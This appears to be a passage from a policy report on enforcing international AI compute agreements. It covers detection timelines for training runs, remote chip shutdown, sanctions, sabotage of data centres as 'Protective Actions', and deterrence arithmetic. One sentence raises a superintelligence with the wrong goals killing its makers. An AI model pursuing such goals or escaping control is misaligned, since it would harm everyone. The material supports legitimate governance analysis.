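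Even an accurate finding may lead to no action. Malcolm Wallop, a Republican senator who had advised on arms talks, complained in the 1980s that the American debate over Soviet violations had become quibbling over technical and legal trivia, which he thought distracted from the more important question of how strong the United States still was.

The draft by Scher and colleagues gives the United States and China all the technical body's records, so neither has to rely on staff who might be biased or timid. But the two countries could reach opposite conclusions from the same records, with no higher authority to settle the dispute.

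### When the finding comes after the model

The formal findings in the nuclear cases took between nine months and six years. An AI inspectorate could be much faster, but possibly not fast enough. Under the draft by Scher and colleagues, the process would take 36 days if staff need two weeks to analyse a lead, the accused state uses its five days to reply, the Council votes in two days, entry takes one day, and inspectors need another two weeks on site.

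A run of 10^26 FLOP on 100,000 H100s takes 29 days, so it would be over before the finding even if the lead had arrived on the first day. On 25,000 H100s, the same run takes just under four months. If the lead came after a month, the run would be more than half complete by the time of the finding, and the operator would have saved copies of the partly trained model. A compulsory pause from the day inspectors arrived would stop the run two weeks earlier than waiting for the finding.

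Daley argues that a system which detects a run only after someone has trained and copied the model provides "information, not a warning". This criticism is serious, but late detection could still help the other parties improve their defences, stop the violator's next run and find out how it evaded detection. They could also resume their own training, but that would be a failure for an agreement meant to prevent dangerous models.

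They could also try to limit the model's use. Scher and colleagues note that once a dangerous model exists, an agreement has to control inference as well as training, which requires more intrusive checks. The 800-gigabyte example model would fit in the memory of a dozen H100s, and their draft requires registration only at 16, so a violator could run one copy almost anywhere. Running 10,000 copies separately would take about 120,000 chips, which would be much harder to hide. Controlling chips could therefore limit how widely the violator used the model, even if nobody could recover the file.

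### Responses short of force

Scher and colleagues would let the Council require extra monitoring, make the violator give up chips, call for sanctions or recommend stronger action. Baker and colleagues add other options, including withdrawing security guarantees or a share in the benefits of AI, and using hardware that can switch chips off.

| Response | What it could achieve | Main objection |
|---|---|---|
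| Extra inspections | Make a second violation harder | Too mild to deter a determined government |
| Stopping chip supplies | Limit later and larger runs | Leaves existing chips working, and is weak against a state that makes its own |
| Economic sanctions | Raise the cost of continuing | Slow, and allies of the violator may not join |
| Shutting down or surrendering chips | End training at known sites | Needs the violator's cooperation or a remote switch |
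| Resuming training | Deny the violator a lead | Ends the restraint that the agreement was meant to secure |

A remote switch would act fastest, but a government would be reluctant to run hospitals or air defences on chips that a rival could disable. Baker and colleagues suggest requiring several parties to approve any use of the switch. That would reduce the danger of abuse but could let an ally of the violator block the shutdown.

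Daley recommends starting with enhanced inspections or the suspension of market access. Governments can reverse gradual responses if the finding proves wrong, and are more likely to use them than severe ones. An agreement whose only penalty was war would in practice have no penalty for a small violation. However, a state that expects six months of warnings and mild sanctions could finish its model first and negotiate afterwards.

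A violator might also stop hiding. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that their draft agreement leaves chips in use, so a state could openly break it and train quickly. If the parties instead dismantled the chips and the factories that make them, a violator might need a decade or more to rebuild, but the world would lose the chips' legitimate uses.

### Force and mistaken findings

The draft's final measures are called Protective Actions. A party could sabotage a project through cyberattacks, seize chips or destroy a data centre. Force is supposed to be a last resort after sanctions, visa bans and an appeal to the UN Security Council. The attacker must limit harm to civilians, publish its reasons and its conditions for stopping, and stop once the threat has gone. It may not use the attack to take territory or change a government. The other parties agree not to treat a proper action as aggression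 or retaliate for it.

Scher and colleagues want this in writing because they think states would act against such a threat anyway, and that clear rules would deter violators and limit abuse. Their draft leaves large gaps. A single party may attack without a vote, and the Council reviews the attack only afterwards. The consensus rule would apparently let the United States or China block a finding critical of its own attack. The draft also waives the earlier steps in "time-sensitive situations", which could include almost any case because a training run may take only weeks.

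The worst danger is an attack based on a mistake. If each finding has a 90 per cent chance of being right, and governments use force after ten of them, there is a 65 per cent chance that they will attack at least one innocent country. The invasion of Iraq showed that governments can go to war over a weapons programme that does not exist. If a nuclear-armed state's data centre were bombed, it might retaliate despite any agreement it had signed, particularly if it knew that the accusation was false.

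Some strategists expect sabotage even without a treaty. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* describes a theory in which states watch their rivals' progress towards superintelligence and sabotage anyone who gets close, moving up a "perilous but structured escalation ladder". The problem in the title is the difficulty of seeing how close a rival is. A state with poor information might attack a harmless project, or wait until a dangerous one had finished. Good inspections could make mistaken attacks less likely by showing which projects are harmless, and this may be a better argument for an inspectorate than its ability to identify targets.

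### Whether imperfect detection deters

Detection does not have to be certain to discourage cheating. *There is no need for mutually trusted chips*, a post on the forum LessWrong, borrows an idea from cryptography called the covert adversary, an opponent who cheats only if the expected cost of being caught is low enough. Let *d* be the chance of catching a violator in time, *G* what it gains if it succeeds and *C* what it loses if caught. Cheating does not pay on average if

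*d* × *C* > (1 − *d*) × *G*

With the 79 per cent chance of detection in the first example, a penalty of slightly more than a quarter of the gain would be enough. With the 27 per cent chance at the military base, the penalty would have to be 2.7 times the gain.

Fred Iklé, an American strategist, argued in *The Violation of Arms-Control Agreements* (1960) that the risk of detection does not deter a violator who expects to gain more from the violation than it will lose from the consequences. The consequences he considered were world opinion, the political reaction of the injured country, military steps to restore the position that country would have had without an agreement, and measures that go further. For AI, restoring the position would mean that the injured country resumes its own training, and going further could mean sabotage.

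In a 1961 article, *After Detection – What?*, Iklé asked what should follow once a violation is discovered. Germany's open violations of the Treaty of Versailles had already shown that detection can fail to bring enforcement. In March 1935 Germany announced that it had an air force and was introducing conscription, both of which the treaty prohibited. Britain protested, but three months later it signed an agreement that let Germany build a larger navy than the treaty allowed.

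Deterrence is hardest when a government expects to gain more from a violation than any penalty could take away. A government that expected to gain a permanent lead in AI and use it to dominate the world within a year might accept any sanctions its rivals could impose before then.

One reply is that a government may gain nothing by cheating. *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, a discussion of MIRI's proposal, contrasts nuclear weapons, which give their owner an advantage, with a superintelligence that has the wrong goals, which would kill its makers along with everyone else. This argument should deter a government that believes it, but it would have the least effect on the government most likely to cheat, which is one that trusts its own scientists to control the system.

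Another approach is to reduce what a developer could gain by cheating. Plan A, from the forecasting group AI Futures Project, would let monitored projects keep adding chips while tightly limiting progress in algorithms. According to a comment in *Additional research for Plan A*, algorithms can spread to a covert project but large numbers of chips cannot. A covert project would therefore fall further behind the legal ones. The group estimates that investigators could trace 98.5 per cent of existing chips, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*. The remaining 1.5 per cent of the 20.2 million chips that Epoch AI counted would still be about 300,000. If these were all H100s, they could finish a training run of 10^26 FLOP in ten days.

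Whether that matters depends on the kind of agreement. Under Plan A, the violator's rivals would probably already have better models. Under a halt like MIRI's, no rival would be ahead, so the same 300,000 chips would be far more useful to a violator, and inspectors would need a much better chance of finding them.
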